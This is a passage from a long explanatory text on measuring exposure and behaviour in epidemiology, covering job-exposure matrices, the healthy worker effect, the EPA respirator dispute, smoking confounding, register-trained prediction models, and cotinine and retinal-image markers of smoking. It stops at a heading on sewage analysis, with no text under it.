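A matrix mostly produces Berkson error, in which the true exposure X scatters around the recorded exposure W, so that X = W + U, where U is the worker's individual deviation. Suppose the yearly number of cases per 1,000 workers is 2 + 10X, and the average exposure is 0.1 mg/m³ in one job and 0.5 mg/m³ in another. The first job will have 3 cases per 1,000 and the second 7, however widely workers differ within each job. Dividing the difference of 4 cases by the difference of 0.4 mg/m³ gives 10, the correct increase in cases per mg/m³. Individual differences add noise, so the study needs more people, but they do not bias the result.

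This works only if the job averages are right and risk rises in a straight line with exposure. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* disputes the common assumption that group estimates cause only Berkson error and that Berkson error is harmless. When experts misjudge a cell, the error affects everyone in that job, and the same worker year after year, so enrolling more people doesn't cancel it. The study found that such shared errors can substantially distort results in the Cox model, a standard method for relating exposure to the rate of disease over time. It recommends estimating exposure for each worker where possible, and lists individual work practices among the sources of shared error. Epidemiologists can also adjust for Berkson error, but *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* notes open questions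 about how robust the adjustments are.

### Same title, different exposure

In *A comprehensive evaluation of within- and between-worker components of occupational exposure to chemical agents*, Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport (1993) analyzed about 20,000 measurements from workers whose exposure had been measured more than once. The repeated measurements let them separate lasting differences between workers from day-to-day changes. They grouped the workers by job title and factory. In just 42 of the 165 groups (25%), the average exposures of 95% of the workers fell within a twofold range. In about 30% of the groups, the range was more than tenfold. A national matrix combines many factories in each row, so the workers behind each average probably differ even more.

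Exposure varies among workers with the same job title partly because they behave differently. One welder may lean over the plume while another keeps his head out of it. Someone in a hurry may blow dust off a bench with compressed air instead of vacuuming it, or switch off a noisy extractor fan. But people with the same title can also have different tasks or stand at different distances from the machine. Kromhout and colleagues found that features of the workplace, such as whether the work was outdoors, had a clear influence on day-to-day variation but not on the differences between workers. Habits could therefore matter a good deal, but this finding doesn't measure their effect.

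Exposure can also differ by sex. *Five decades of occupational cancer epidemiology* mentions that researchers built a separate matrix for men's and women's exposure to magnetic fields because a matrix designed for men could misclassify women.

An air sampler clipped to a collar also does not measure how much a respirator reduces what a worker inhales. If a respirator cuts the concentration to a tenth, a worker who wears it for the whole shift inhales 10% of what they would without it. One who takes it off for a tenth of the shift inhales 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%, nearly twice as much. A beard or a poor fit can have a similar effect even if the worker never takes the respirator off.

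### The healthy worker effect

The healthy worker effect can mislead epidemiologists who compare workers with the general population, even if their exposure estimates are perfect. People who are seriously ill often can't get or keep a job, so a workforce starts out healthier than the public.

Suppose 10% of the public are too ill to work and die at a rate of 55 per 1,000 a year, while the rest die at 5 per 1,000. The public's overall rate is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10 per 1,000. If a solvent raises factory workers' death rate by 40%, from 5 to 7 per 1,000, their rate is still 30% below the public's, so a simple comparison would make the solvent look protective.

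Comparing these workers with other workers removes much of the problem. A second form of the effect persists because people leave jobs that make them ill. If a fifth of new bakers start wheezing from flour dust and quit within two years, the bakers with the most years of exposure all come from the remaining four fifths. Wheezing will then seem most common among people with the least cumulative exposure. Simply adjusting for whether someone is still at work can fail, because past exposure causes people to leave and leaving lowers their later exposure.

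To interpret the figures, an analyst or an AI needs to know that illness makes people more likely to leave their jobs. This is a response rule, the third of the four grades of behavioral knowledge. It does not describe how a baker weighs his breathing problems against his wages.

### Whether regulators should assume that workers wear respirators

Averaging exposure across careful and careless workers may be good enough for a study of past disease. But a regulator deciding whether a chemical is safe to use has to state what workers do now, which has led to a long dispute in the United States.

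The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), as amended in 2016, requires EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" under its conditions of use, meaning the known, intended or reasonably foreseen circumstances in which people make, use or dispose of it. The law names workers among the groups that may be at greater risk, but it does not settle whether the conditions of use include a worker's use of a respirator.

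The answer can decide the outcome. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 40 mg/m³ of a solvent, the highest safe exposure is 10, and the respirators cut exposure to a tenth (all invented figures):

| Assumption | Average exposure (mg/m³) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wears one all the time | 4 | Safe |
| Workers wear them 90% of the time | 7.6 | Safe |
| Workers wear them 70% of the time | 14.8 | Unsafe |
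| Nobody wears one | 40 | Unsafe |

The result changes at about 83%. The average can also hide who is at risk. If 70% means that three workers in ten never wear a respirator, those three inhale the full 40.

In its first ten evaluations under the amended law, EPA generally assumed, for many but not all uses of each chemical, that workers had protective equipment and used it properly. EPA says it relied on public comments that employers provide equipment and follow safety standards. In 2020, it found that methylene chloride, a solvent and paint stripper, posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses. In a court brief, the environmental group NRDC (2021) argued that unsupported assumptions about equipment had let EPA avoid finding unreasonable risk for six workplace uses.

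In June 2021, after a change of administration, EPA announced that it would revisit these decisions. Its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made the new approach binding. When EPA determines risk, it can no longer count any reduction in exposure from assumed use of protective equipment. EPA argued that some workers aren't covered by Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standards, some employers violate those standards, and some equipment doesn't fit or work. The agency could still consider equipment later, when choosing how to control a risk. According to AIHA's *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA’s Risk Evaluation Process* (2024), EPA acknowledged that many employers do protect their workers.

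Unions thought this too weak and sued. They argued that TSCA forbids any consideration of protective equipment in the evaluation, according to Harvard EELP's *Chemical Risk Evaluations* (2025). Lyskawa (2024), in *Unions Say EPA Rule Contains Protective Wear Loophole*, reported that two major unions told the court the rule still let EPA consider protective equipment.

In September 2025, under a different administration, EPA proposed to reverse the rule. Under the proposal, EPA would "take into account reasonably available information" on how workplaces use ventilation, work procedures and protective equipment. EPA called the 2024 wording confusing and biased toward evidence of noncompliance. It said it would consider evidence pointing either way, so the proposal does not restore a blanket assumption that everyone wears a respirator.

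Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Chemical Risk Plan Draws Industry Support, State Pushback* (2025) reported that the chemical company Olin supported the change. Olin argued that companies require protective equipment, so its use is a known circumstance that EPA must consider. The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups replied that research shows workers don't always have or use it. UCSF PRHE (2025), a university program on reproductive health and the environment, asked EPA to ban any consideration of the equipment.

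In a letter to Congress, the AFL-CIO (2025), the largest U.S. union federation, called it unreasonable to assume that "all workers wear respirators all day every day". Respirators can be uncomfortable, fit badly and make it hard to talk. The federation also pointed out that no OSHA standard requires a respirator when exposure is below OSHA's own limit, and that EPA has found unreasonable risks at far lower levels. For methylene chloride, EPA's 2024 limit was 2 parts per million over eight hours, while OSHA's is 25. A worker exposed to 10 parts per million could therefore be well above the level EPA considered safe without any OSHA standard requiring a respirator. This objection is stronger than the one about discomfort because it applies even if every employer obeys the law.

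The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless sided with industry in September 2026 and struck down the methylene chloride rule. According to The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the court held that EPA must consider workers' use of equipment if substantial evidence shows that they use it. Commenters had submitted such evidence. The Review's *What’s Next for the Future of TSCA* reports that the judges did not accept gaps in OSHA's coverage or possible violations as reasons to disregard EPA's earlier findings about workplace practice. The ruling binds only courts in that circuit. In Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*, the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future said the ruling would put people at risk of cancer and fatal poisoning.

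EPA sent its final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget on November 4, 2026. The rule was still under review on November 23, when The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) appeared. Such reviews usually take up to 90 days.

EPA doesn't need to study workers if it assumes that everybody or nobody wears a respirator. A rule based on evidence requires data on what workers do, and EPA has started asking for it. AIHA (2026) reported that the agency's final evaluations of five phthalates, used as plasticizers, still left out protective equipment in December 2025. But The National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026) lists questions on one of these solvents about whether and how workers use protective equipment and how often they do each task in a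 shift. Companies with good safety programs have the most reason to answer, so an average based on their replies could make the rest of the industry look more careful than it is.

### What a matrix reveals about a person

On its own, a matrix contains only behavioral statistics, the first of the four grades. An AI could learn from it how much wood dust sawmill workers breathe, but nothing about any particular worker.

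FINJEM includes behavioral and psychosocial factors, and researchers have used it to study sedentary work and heavy lifting as well as chemicals. *Job-Exposure Matrix* describes O\*NET, a public American database that uses expert opinion and workers' own reports to rate the physical and psychological demands of more than 800 occupations. A system trained on O\*NET could learn which jobs people find stressful.

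Occupational averages seem to capture some working conditions poorly. In *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors*, researchers could not detect the expected links between working conditions and depression or back pain until they corrected for misclassification. Their matrix was better at identifying occupations with little control over the work than those with little social support. One plausible reason is that support varies more than control within an occupation. Bus drivers follow similar timetables at every depot, for example, but some have more supportive bosses than others.

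The work histories reveal more about individual workers than the matrix does. *Occupational exposures and exacerbations of asthma and COPD* used a Danish database with a job title for every wage earner in every year since 1970. *Time trends in occupational exposure to chemicals in Sweden* linked occupations to demographic and labor market data for all working residents aged 18 to 64. These are individual records, the second grade, and they show when someone changed trade or stopped work. Job titles also indicate social position. The matrix assigns each record a group average exposure, so the combined data can seem more specific to each person than they are.

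Each job description needs a code before a matrix can be used, and researchers have begun to assign these codes with language models. In *Breaking the HISCO Barrier*, Dahl, Johansen and Vedel (2024) trained a model on 14 million descriptions in 13 languages to assign codes from a classification of historical occupations, and reported accuracy above 90%. A wrong code puts a worker in the wrong row of the matrix, so the true exposure no longer scatters around the average for the assigned job, as it would with Berkson error.

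The coding also discards much of what people wrote. One man might describe his job as "gluing soles, by the window because the fumes gave me headaches", and another as "gluing soles". Both would get the code for shoemaker and the same estimated solvent exposure.

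## Smoking, work and social position in cohort and register data

Epidemiologists can't tell from job histories alone whether a solvent or cigarettes caused a disease, so they also need data on how people live. Some of these data come from cohorts, which are groups of people whom researchers question and examine over many years, and some from registers, which are official records that cover almost every resident in the Nordic countries. Researchers now also train AI models on both.

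### Why a study of diesel exhaust records smoking

Suppose researchers want to know whether diesel exhaust causes lung cancer. In this diagram, an arrow means that one thing affects another:

```
social position ──→ job with diesel exhaust ──→ lung cancer
       │                                             ↑
       └──────────────→ smoking ─────────────────────┘
```

Researchers want to measure how exhaust exposure at work affects cancer risk. Social position influences both the jobs people hold and whether they smoke, and smoking causes cancer, so differences in smoking confound the comparison between exposed and unexposed workers. Researchers can remove this confounding by comparing smokers with smokers and nonsmokers with nonsmokers.

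Education, income and neighborhood can also affect health. People with less schooling may see a doctor later, and a low-income family may live beside a busy road and breathe exhaust at home too. Such conditions, in which people grow up, live and work, are called social determinants of health. Some also serve as proxies for factors a study didn't measure. If a study has no smoking data, adjusting for education removes part of the distortion from smoking, because people with less schooling often smoke more.

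Adjusting for every variable would be a mistake. If exhaust inflames the lungs and the inflammation leads to cancer, comparing people with equally inflamed lungs would hide some of the harm. Researchers therefore have to decide which variables affect which, and some of those decisions are about behavior, such as whether people who smoke take driving jobs or driving jobs lead people to smoke.

### How much an unrecorded habit can distort a result

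Epidemiologists often express an effect as a relative risk, the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. If nobody recorded smoking, the relative risk that a study finds is

apparent relative risk = true relative risk × [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)].

Here R is the factor by which smoking multiplies the risk, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of smokers among exposed and unexposed people. The formula assumes that R is the same in both groups.

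Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, and 70% of exposed workers smoke, compared with 50% of the unexposed. The exposure itself does nothing, so the true relative risk is 1. If a nonsmoker's risk is 1 unit, the average risks are:

- Exposed: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3
- Unexposed: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

The apparent relative risk is 7.3 / 5.5 ≈ 1.33, so a harmless exposure seems to raise the risk by a third. Even if every exposed worker smoked, the apparent relative risk would be 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8, so smoking alone could not explain a tripling of the risk.

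Researchers use very different values for R. *Comparison of a 10-Year Cumulative Age-Standardized Incidence Rate of Lung Cancer* uses 2.58 for current smokers in Korea. *A reevaluation of selected mortality risks*, a study of workers exposed to acrylonitrile, uses 19.1 for people who have ever smoked. With the smoking rates in the example, these values give apparent relative risks of 1.18 and 1.36.

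Correcting for smoking can matter even when smoking rates differ little. *Risk assessment of diesel exhaust and lung cancer* applied the correction to a study by Garshick and colleagues in which exposed workers died of lung cancer at 1.40 times the expected rate. If 47.1% of the workers smoked, compared with 40.9% of the general population, the ratio falls to 1.24, so the difference in smoking would account for two fifths of the apparent excess.

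Neither percentage came from the workers themselves, and studies often use figures from other groups in this way. *Low radon exposures and lung cancer risk* combined three cohorts of uranium miners that had no smoking data, so it used smoking rates from another study of miners. *Impact of confounding by smoking on cancer risk estimates in cohort studies* simulated cohorts of radiation workers and found that leaving out smoking overstated the radiation risk by about 110% in its main setting, and that the size of the cohort made little difference.

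*Adjustment for tobacco smoking and alcohol consumption by simultaneous analysis* inferred smoking from cancer rates. Tobacco and alcohol cause several kinds of cancer, so people in an occupation with high rates of all of them probably smoke and drink more. Waiters had high rates of these cancers and farmers had low ones. If the adjusted figures are right, the unadjusted lung cancer ratios for various occupations ranged from 50% too low to 62% too high. The method is weaker because lung cancer is both the best indicator of smoking and one of the diseases under study. But it shows that an AI could use a table of cancer rates, without any smoking data, to learn in which occupations people smoke more.

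The usual correction needs only two smoking rates and a risk ratio, so a developer could apply it in advance, as with the diet surveys.

### Rank and death in the civil service

The best-known evidence on social position and health comes from British civil servants. The first Whitehall study examined 18,403 men aged 40 to 64 between 1967 and 1969, according to *Why Do Males in Scotland Die Younger than Those in England?*. Whitehall II began in 1985 with 10,308 men and women. *Sitting Behavior and Obesity* describes its purpose as finding the biological mechanisms behind social inequalities in heart disease and diabetes. *Socioeconomic Status and Reduced Kidney Function in the Whitehall II Study* lists 1992 salaries from £7,387 at the bottom of the clerical and support grades to £87,620 at the top of the administrative grades. Even the lowest-paid participants had office or support jobs in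 government, so the study does not compare the rich with the destitute.

*Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality* compares Whitehall II with GAZEL, a cohort of employees of the French national gas and electricity company. Its hazard ratio is the death rate in the lowest occupational position divided by the rate in the highest, after adjusting for age and sex.

| | Whitehall II | GAZEL |
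|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio, lowest position against highest | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Reduction after adjusting for smoking | 32% | 4% |
| Reduction after adjusting for diet | 25% | 4% |
| Reduction after adjusting for physical activity | 21% | 8% |
| Reduction after adjusting for all health behaviors | 75% | 19% |

In Whitehall II, people in the lowest positions died at 1.62 times the rate of those in the highest, and health behaviors explained an estimated 75% of the difference (95% confidence interval 44% to 149%). In GAZEL, a cohort from a French company, the gap between ranks was at least as wide, but behavior explained little of it, well below the lower end of the Whitehall II interval. One plausible reason is that smoking and diet differed less by rank there.

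In these studies smoking is one of the steps by which low rank leads to early death, rather than a confounder, so adjusting for it shows how much of the gradient is due to smoking. An AI system trained on Whitehall II could use a person's grade as a rough proxy for how they live, but the same inference might fail in France.

### Patients who took their placebo

Epidemiologists can adjust for smoking because they know to ask about it. The Coronary Drug Project is a famous case in which the relevant behavior was harder to identify. This randomized trial of several drugs enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and gave 2,787 of them a placebo. In 1980, the trial's researchers reported that men who took their placebo faithfully survived longer than men who did not.

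*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that, before adjustment, five-year survival in the placebo group was 10.9 percentage points higher among patients who took their pills regularly than among those who didn't. That is a large gap for a group in which 20.9% died within five years. The pills can't explain it unless a placebo itself prevents death.

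Adherence is how closely patients follow their treatment. In this trial, clinicians looked at the pill bottles at each visit and estimated how much of the prescribed dose each man had taken. About a third of the men fell below the 80% cutoff, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*.

The pill count could reflect either a man's other habits or his declining health. Men who manage to take nine pills a day may also smoke less, exercise more and keep taking their other medicines. Alternatively, men whose health is getting worse may stop taking pills because they feel too ill. Other trials have found the same pattern. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites an analysis of women on placebo in which those who took less than 80% of it had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.56 times the death rate.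 It also cites a study linking better adherence to fewer road and workplace accidents. The link with accidents fits the first explanation better, since people who are careful about their pills are probably careful drivers too.

The 1980 researchers adjusted for many traits but could not remove the gap, which helped convince others that nobody could fairly compare patients who take their pills with patients who do not. Murray and Hernán, who had better statistical methods, used 39 traits from the start of the trial, including smoking, physical activity, blood pressure and heart tracings, and updated most of them at later visits. They then gave more weight to men whose pill-taking was unusual for someone in their condition. If only one in four men with worsening symptoms kept taking the pills, each man who did would count about four times.

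The first analysis, in 2016, reduced the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5. In the 2018 version, five models gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. The intervals around these later estimates are wide (−12.2 to 13.2 in the main model), so the 2018 results alone can't rule out a large gap. Together, the two analyses suggest that adherence was mostly a proxy for health and habits that the trial had recorded.

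Research on hormone therapy after menopause shows how health-related behavior can bias results when researchers can't account for it. Observational studies suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease, but in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported no such protection in a trial that randomly assigned women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Women who chose the therapy tended to be wealthier and more attentive to their health, and researchers had attributed some of the benefits of that way of life to the hormones. This was probably not the whole explanation, since many women in the trial were also well past menopause when they started treatment.

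An AI that read pharmacy records literally would make the same mistake. It might conclude that a drug prevents car crashes because patients who collect it on time have fewer crashes. To avoid this, it needs to account for the other ways in which people who take their pills behave differently, though, as with the healthy worker effect, it doesn't need information about what they think.

### What life2vec learned from Danish registers

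In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a model, life2vec, on the official records of Danish residents from 2008 to 2015. The labor records give each person's income, job type, industry, working hours, benefits and municipality. The health records give hospital diagnoses, whether the case was urgent, and whether the person stayed in the hospital. The model also received each person's sex, month and year of birth, and whether they were of Danish origin. Its input data had no field for smoking, diet or opinions.

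The researchers turned every entry into a short "sentence" of codes and arranged each person's sentences by date. Training then had two stages:

1. The model learned to fill in codes that the researchers had hidden, and to recognize histories in which they had swapped events. Nobody told it what the codes meant, yet it arranged the 100 income levels in the correct order.
2. For each prediction task, the researchers supplied the answers for some people and adjusted the model to predict them for others.

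*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, a preprint by Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), reports how well the model life2vec predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 78.8% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%. On the second measure, a model that used only age and sex scored 55.5%, and an older type of neural network with the same data as life2vec scored 77.8%. Most of the improvement over age and sex therefore came from the detailed records rather than from life2vec's new design.

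Life2vec's predictions also followed a social gradient. A high income or a managerial job moved them toward survival, while being male or having a psychiatric diagnosis moved them toward death. These associations do not establish causes, since illness, for example, can reduce a person's income before it kills them.

The second task was to predict personality, using answers to ten statements about extraversion from a standard questionnaire that 9,794 Danes had completed in a separate survey. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings" from 1 to 5. Life2vec predicted the answers slightly better than chance for most of the statements. The published chart of scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ends at 0.25. Life2vec was significantly better than the older network on four of the ten statements. On the statement about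 making friends in a new place, the older network did better than chance but life2vec did not.

The researchers trained the model in two stages, first on records alone and then on people's questionnaire answers. The experiment shows that work and hospital records contain some information about extraversion, and that a model can extract it when it has examples to learn from. It does not show that a model trained only on the records would represent shyness.

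Some of the information may also be quite superficial. One statement is about preferring jobs with active social interaction to working alone, and a respondent's job code is an obvious clue to that preference. The answers are also self-reported, so they partly reflect how people want to appear, as in the diet surveys.

A developer who withheld the questionnaires would keep an AI from learning to predict the answers directly. But the records would still contain clues to the answers, and someone who later obtained a few thousand answers could train the AI to use those clues.

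### Disease histories and the models of 2026

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the disease histories of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death. Its input is a list of diagnoses with the person's age at each, plus sex, body mass index, and indicators of smoking and drinking, so it has limited information about people's lives.

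Delphi-2M's accuracy score measures how often it ranks someone who gets a disease above someone of similar age and the same sex who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood marker. When it simulated people's future diagnoses from age 60, it got 17% right in the first year and under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12% to 13% from age and sex alone.

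Delphi-2M uses smoking, drinking and body mass to predict disease, but its developers deliberately did not train it to predict those traits. Someone who wanted to build a medical AI with little knowledge of behavior could copy this design. The design would not remove all such knowledge, because a history of smoking-related diseases is a proxy for smoking.

Wei, Dan and Wu (2026), in *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin*, add social determinants of health to a disease model through codes that doctors already use, including those for accidents and for problems with housing or work. They say these codes give only limited information about social determinants. A doctor who never asks about housing won't enter a code for homelessness, so a missing code doesn't mean the patient has a home.

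Some newer models are built on a pretrained language model instead of being trained from scratch. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turns register histories into text so that such a model can predict who will move to a new home. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to the histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. The model correctly predicted both the type of the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method.

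Liu and colleagues also report that the model reproduced the gender wage gap and the "motherhood penalty", the loss of earnings after having children, "from discrete event sequences alone". This claim is doubtful because the language model was probably trained on text about both before it was trained on any survey data, and the researchers credit that earlier training with much of its performance. To test the claim, they would have to look for the same patterns in a model trained only on the survey. The starting model matters more here than the records for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI.

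### Predicting births without knowing who wants a child

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that provides a clear test of what registers leave out. The organizers asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Teams trained their models on survey answers from fewer than 1,000 people in one part of the competition, and on register data for about 4 million people, going back to 1995, in the other.

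The organizers scored the entries with F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child (recall), and 55% of those it identified had one (precision), giving an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model identified 66%, with a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.76. Part of this difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample. Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two ways, which lowered the survey model's F1 to 0.68 and 0.63 respectively. The survey model also made smaller errors than the register model when both made predictions for the same people.

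Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A simple model using these answers alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries did better. When the organizers removed these answers from two strong models, the models did substantially worse, and the other answers could not make up for the loss, at least in a sample of this size.

Neither more data nor a more advanced model closed the gap for the registers. The score hardly improved with data on more than 100,000 people. A version of life2vec and an adapted language model each scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. An AI trained on such registers would have a great deal of information about couples' incomes, homes and previous children, but much less about whether they wanted another child.

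Births would not be fully predictable even if we knew what everyone wanted, because couples who try to conceive may take one month or two years, some pregnancies miscarry, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues simulated these chance events and estimated that the best possible survey model would score between 0.86 and 0.94.

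## Behavior inferred from biological samples, medical images and sewage

Laboratory measurements would reveal much about people's habits to an AI even if its developer deleted the diaries, diet surveys and job histories so that it would learn only about bodies. Smoking, drinking coffee and taking medicine all leave chemicals in the body, and many of these later end up in the sewer.

### Cotinine and the smoking question

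The liver converts most of the nicotine that a person absorbs into cotinine. Nicotine leaves the blood within hours, but cotinine has a half-life of about 16 hours. If a smoker with 200 nanograms of cotinine per milliliter of blood (ng/mL) stops smoking, the level after t hours is

200 × 0.5^(t/16),

which gives 25 ng/mL after two days and 12.5 after 64 hours.

In NHANES, a U.S. health survey, cotinine levels form two peaks with a gap at about 10 to 15 ng/mL. According to *Sociodemographic characteristics and diabetes predict invalid self-reported non-smoking in a population-based study*, nonsmokers exposed to secondhand smoke reach 10 to 13 ng/mL at most, so the study counts anyone at 15 or above as a smoker. *Overview of Cotinine Cutoff Values for Smoking Status Classification* found cut-offs from 3 to 20 ng/mL in 14 studies, eight of which used 14 or 15.

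The best cut-off has fallen over time, probably because nonsmokers now breathe less smoke. *Higher Levels of Urinary Thiocyanate, a Biomarker of Cruciferous Vegetable Intake* uses 3 ng/mL, which Benowitz and colleagues recommended after comparing about 16,000 Americans. *Effect of Second-Hand Smoke Exposure on Establishing Urinary Cotinine-Based Optimal Cut-Off Values* reports that the best cut-off for urine in Korea fell from 86.5 µg/L in 2008 to 11.5 µg/L in 2018. With a cut-off of 3 ng/mL in blood, the smoker in the example would have to abstain for about four days to pass as a nonsmoker.

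The share of self-reported nonsmokers whom the cotinine test contradicts varies widely. In a Canadian study of pregnant women, *Exposure to tobacco smoke and validation of smoking status during pregnancy*, 18 of the 1,823 who said they didn't smoke (1%) had a smoker's cotinine level. Only 123 women in the study had a level that high, so those 18 were 15% of the apparent smokers. Self-reports missed the largest share of smokers among women with the most education and income.

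In a 2024 survey in Vietnam, the figure was 9.9%. Some of these people may have answered truthfully. *Urinary cotinine concentration as a biomarker of environmental exposure to Nicotine* reported a smoker's level of cotinine in 19.2% of people exposed to secondhand smoke, compared with 3.5% of people from nonsmoking households.

In the country of Georgia, the gap between reported and cotinine-detected smoking was proportionally much larger among women than men. *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* found that 50.5% of men said they smoked, while cotinine indicated that 55.2% did. Among women, 5.1% said they smoked and cotinine indicated that 11.9% did, so more than half of the women with a smoker's cotinine level had denied smoking. Secondhand smoke could again explain part of this, but many of the women probably hid their smoking because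 others disapprove of it.

As with doubly labeled water and diet, comparing people's answers with the measurement shows what they conceal. Deleting the answers would prevent the AI from seeing who had denied smoking. But because the readings form two peaks, it could still separate most smokers from nonsmokers, even without labels for either group.

Cotinine can also help predict later behavior. *Investigating the added value of biomarkers compared with self-reported smoking* followed British adolescents and found that a smoker's cotinine level predicted e-cigarette use at age 22 at least as well as self-reported smoking at 15 did.

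### Other chemicals in blood and urine

Cotinine testing is an example of biomonitoring, the measurement of chemicals in people's bodies. Some researchers measure many chemicals in the same blood or urine sample to study the exposome, the whole set of exposures a person accumulates over a lifetime.

Some of these chemicals indicate diet. Thiocyanate in urine rises when people eat cabbage, broccoli and related vegetables. It also rises when they smoke, because the body makes it from the cyanide in tobacco smoke. The thiocyanate study therefore included only people with cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, below 3 ng/mL. An AI with both measurements could apply the same cutoff and infer who eats these vegetables.

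Other chemicals in the body indicate social position. In *Socio-Economic Status and Health*, Buekers, Colles and colleagues (2018) combined biomonitoring studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick and waterproof products. They note that PFAS levels in the body generally rise with measures such as income. Levels of bisphenol A, which is used in some plastics and can linings, seem to fall as these measures rise. *Social disparities in exposures to bisphenol A and polyfluoroalkyl chemicals* set out to examine this contrast in NHANES, using the same measures of income, education, occupation and food security for both. A learner could probably guess a person's social position better from both readings than from either alone.

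### Smoking in photographs of the eye

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, can also contain traces of behavior. They show small blood vessels directly, and smoking affects blood vessels. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to predict traits such as age, sex and smoking from these photographs. To predict smoking, they trained on images from 48,101 people in the UK Biobank and tested on images from 12,026 others, about 10% of whom smoked.

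The network reached 0.71 for smoking and 0.97 for sex on the same kind of ranking score as Delphi-2M's, where guessing gives 0.5. The result for sex surprised many eye doctors, who can't tell a man's retina from a woman's. Maps of the parts of the image that most influenced the smoking prediction highlighted the blood vessels.

*Detection of smoking status from retinal images; a Convolutional Neural Network study* (Vaghefi, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, using 165,104 photographs from a diabetes screening program in Auckland. The network identified 62.6% of the smokers' photographs and wrongly flagged 6.1% of the nonsmokers'. If the same rates applied to patients, then in a group of 1,000 that included 90 smokers, the network would flag about 112 people, and about 56 of them would be nonsmokers.

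Even this result may be too favorable. Vaghefi and colleagues describe randomly dividing the photographs, rather than the patients, between training and testing, and they had about two photographs per patient. The network may have been trained on one of a patient's eyes and tested on the other, in which case it could do well by recognizing the patient. It could also have used sex as a clue, since 66% of the smokers were men, compared with 52% of the nonsmokers. When the researchers reduced the photographs to the outlines of the blood vessels, the score fell to 0.58.

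Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* that a network can rely almost entirely on such a clue. Using photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar, they trained a network that seemed to predict testosterone, explaining 54% of its variation, but it had learned to recognize sex, and men have more testosterone than women. When trained only on women, the network explained 3% of the variation, and when trained only on men, 4%. The smaller samples were not the main reason for the drop, because a network trained on half of the data with both sexes still explained 48%.

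The Qatar network for smoking scored 0.78. Gerrits and colleagues ran the single-sex check only on traits they could predict better than this, so nobody knows how much of the score also came from recognizing men.

Most habits seem to leave weaker traces in the eye than smoking does. Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life’s essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, trained a network to predict a health score that averages eight parts, four of them behaviors (diet, exercise, smoking and sleep). They put all of each person's photographs in either the training set or the test set. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.28, so the prediction explained about 8% of the variation. Of the eight parts, the predicted score reflected blood pressure best. People with high and low predicted scores did not differ significantly in exercise.

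A network can also predict a habit that has left no trace in the body. Medical Independent (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained networks to tell from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans or beer. The networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer score is slightly better than Poplin and colleagues' score for smoking. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says these predictions have no medical basis. The networks relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment, and according to Healthcare in Europe they could also learn to tell what year an X-ray was taken.

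The network could plausibly predict diet from features of the image that differ between clinics, because people near different clinics eat different things. Such a prediction would probably fail at a new hospital, but it works on the available data. A developer therefore can't assume that an image contains no dietary information just because the anatomy contains none.

### Calculating cocaine use from sewage

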